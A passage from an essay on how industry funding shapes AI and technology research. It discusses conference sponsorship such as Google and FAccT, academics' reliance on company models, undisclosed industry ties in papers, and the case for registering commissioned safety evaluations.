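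Two of the paper's other findings are weaker than they sound. Gnewuch and colleagues write that 12 percent of company-funded papers had a high impact, against 4 percent of those with public or non-profit funding. But they used a different threshold for each group, so a company-funded paper needed 570 citations to qualify and a publicly funded one needed 893. They also describe company-funded research as insular because it preferentially cites other company-funded work, but papers in the other two groups showed an even stronger preference for citing work from their own group.

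### Google and the FAccT conference

Conferences matter more in computer science than in most fields because researchers publish much of their best work there. Technology companies help pay for them. Abdalla and Abdalla found that NeurIPS had at least two large technology companies in its top tier of sponsors every year from 2015, and later more than five. FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing, took money from Google in each of its first three years.

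In early 2021 the AI ethics conference FAccT suspended Google as a sponsor. VentureBeat's *AI ethics research conference suspends Google sponsorship* reports that Google had just fired Margaret Mitchell, three months after firing Timnit Gebru, her co-leader on the company's Ethical AI team. Both had been examining biases in Google's AI systems. Gebru had also co-founded FAccT, and Mitchell was one of its programme chairs, according to Collective Action in Tech, which records protests by technology workers.

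FAccT's organisers called their suspension of Google's sponsorship a "pause" while they revisited their sponsorship policy, according to Times Higher Education's *Conference suspends Google sponsorship after ethics experts exit*. The conference still accepted money that year from DeepMind, which had the same parent company as Google, according to Princeton CITP's *Recommendations for introducing greater safeguards and transparency into CS conference funding*.

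FAccT's organisers objected to how Google had treated its own researchers, and thought that keeping the company's name on the conference would not be in the community's interest. Nobody had accused Google of using its sponsorship to choose papers, so the episode is evidence about reputation rather than biased findings. It shows that a conference can turn down a major sponsor, at least when it has others. Sponsors may also gain legitimacy from the conference, and FAccT's *Sponsorship Policy* now acknowledges concerns about this.

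Under the new rules, sponsors can give only to a general fund and have no say in an event's organisation or content. This removes the most direct ways to influence a programme. Princeton CITP argues that companies can still affect a field by choosing which events to support and by being present at them. That seems likely, but the effect is hard to measure.

Few other conferences had gone even that far. FAccT's *Sponsorship Policy Review* (2023) found guidelines at NeurIPS but no policy at four other major conferences. These included ICML, one of the largest in machine learning, and AIES, the AI ethics conference where Abdalla and Abdalla presented their warning about company money.

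### What researchers gain from companies

Company support has benefits, some of which independent researchers could hardly replace. In *Collaboration or Corporate Capture*, Aitken, Abdalla and colleagues (2023) examined 100 papers from EMNLP 2022, a leading conference on language processing. They found that 87 used at least one model someone else had trained, and nearly all of those models came from industry. Papers with an industry author also supplied 16 of the 27 new datasets in the sample. A ban on company help would have stopped much of this research.

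Earlier research found that academics with industry funding publish more and can study more novel topics. That may be partly because companies prefer to fund productive people. Strauss and colleagues found that 16 percent of companies' generative AI papers were about safety and reliability, compared with 12 percent of universities' papers.

The same help makes researchers dependent on companies. If a company withdraws a model, others can't repeat the experiments that used it. Company authors also released their code less often, with 75 percent of industry papers in the EMNLP sample, compared with 94 percent of academic ones. Aitken and colleagues caution that reliance on industry does not prove that industry controls the field.

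Critics disagree about how far academics should separate themselves from industry. Abdalla and Abdalla favour eliminating or sharply reducing financial ties, because declaring a conflict of interest doesn't remove it. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues reject complete separation, because academics would lose access to data they can't get elsewhere. The stricter position would be easier to apply to lists of security risks than to tests of unreleased models, which require the developer's cooperation.

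### How much disclosure helps

Readers can take industry ties into account only if researchers disclose them, and in social media research many don't. Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues found that 49 percent of the 295 social media papers they examined had an author with a recent tie to Meta, Google, Microsoft or X, but readers could identify a tie from only 20 percent. Of the 227 papers that declared no competing interests, 42 percent had such a tie.

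The ties include funding, jobs and joint work with a company's employees, and they count even if the paper concerns another company's platform. Many authors probably didn't think they had anything to declare. The team also withheld its data to protect individuals, so outsiders can't check how it classified them. On the other hand, the team may have missed some ties because it could see only public records. Compared with journal editors' CVs, those records showed just 14 percent of the years in which a company had funded an editor.

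Editors and reviewers also have industry ties. About a third of the papers with an academic editor had an editor with a recent industry tie, and none of the published papers disclosed it. Only 82 reviewers were publicly named, and 30 percent of them had such ties. The team estimates that only one paper in five had no industry ties among its authors, editors and reviewers. That estimate assumes that anonymous reviewers resemble the named ones, which may be wrong, but even the directly observed figures are high.

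AI policy has had similar lapses. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) examined an article by 17 researchers who wanted strong evidence before governments adopted far-reaching AI rules. Five of the researchers, including a vice president at Meta and several founders of AI companies, had company affiliations that the article did not list. An October 2024 update stated that some authors had unlisted affiliations but did not name the authors or companies. Casper and colleagues oppose the article's approach to regulation, so they had a reason to look for faults. The omission was still serious, because a legislator would want to know which authors the proposed rules might affect.

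Papers that declare industry funding often don't say what the sponsor did. *Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons* covers 192 statin trials, of which 95 declared industry funding. Only 20 of those 95 explained the sponsor's role, so readers of the other 75 could not tell how much the company had been involved. In 19 of the 20, the sponsor had taken part, for example by supplying the drug, analysing data or helping to write the paper.

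Openness about methods has limits too. In the sample of highly cited trials, 90 percent of those with a publicly available protocol favoured the sponsor, compared with 84 percent of those without one. The difference could be due to chance. Publishing a protocol lets readers see when a company has chosen a weak comparison, but it doesn't make the comparison stronger.

Medicine also has public registries where researchers record a trial before it starts, so that others can notice if the results never appear. Journals that publish technology research don't usually require such registration. If a developer commissioned five safety evaluations and published the two most favourable, both could include complete disclosure statements and readers would still get the wrong impression. If commissioned evaluations were listed in a public register before testing began, readers could at least see that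 three were missing.
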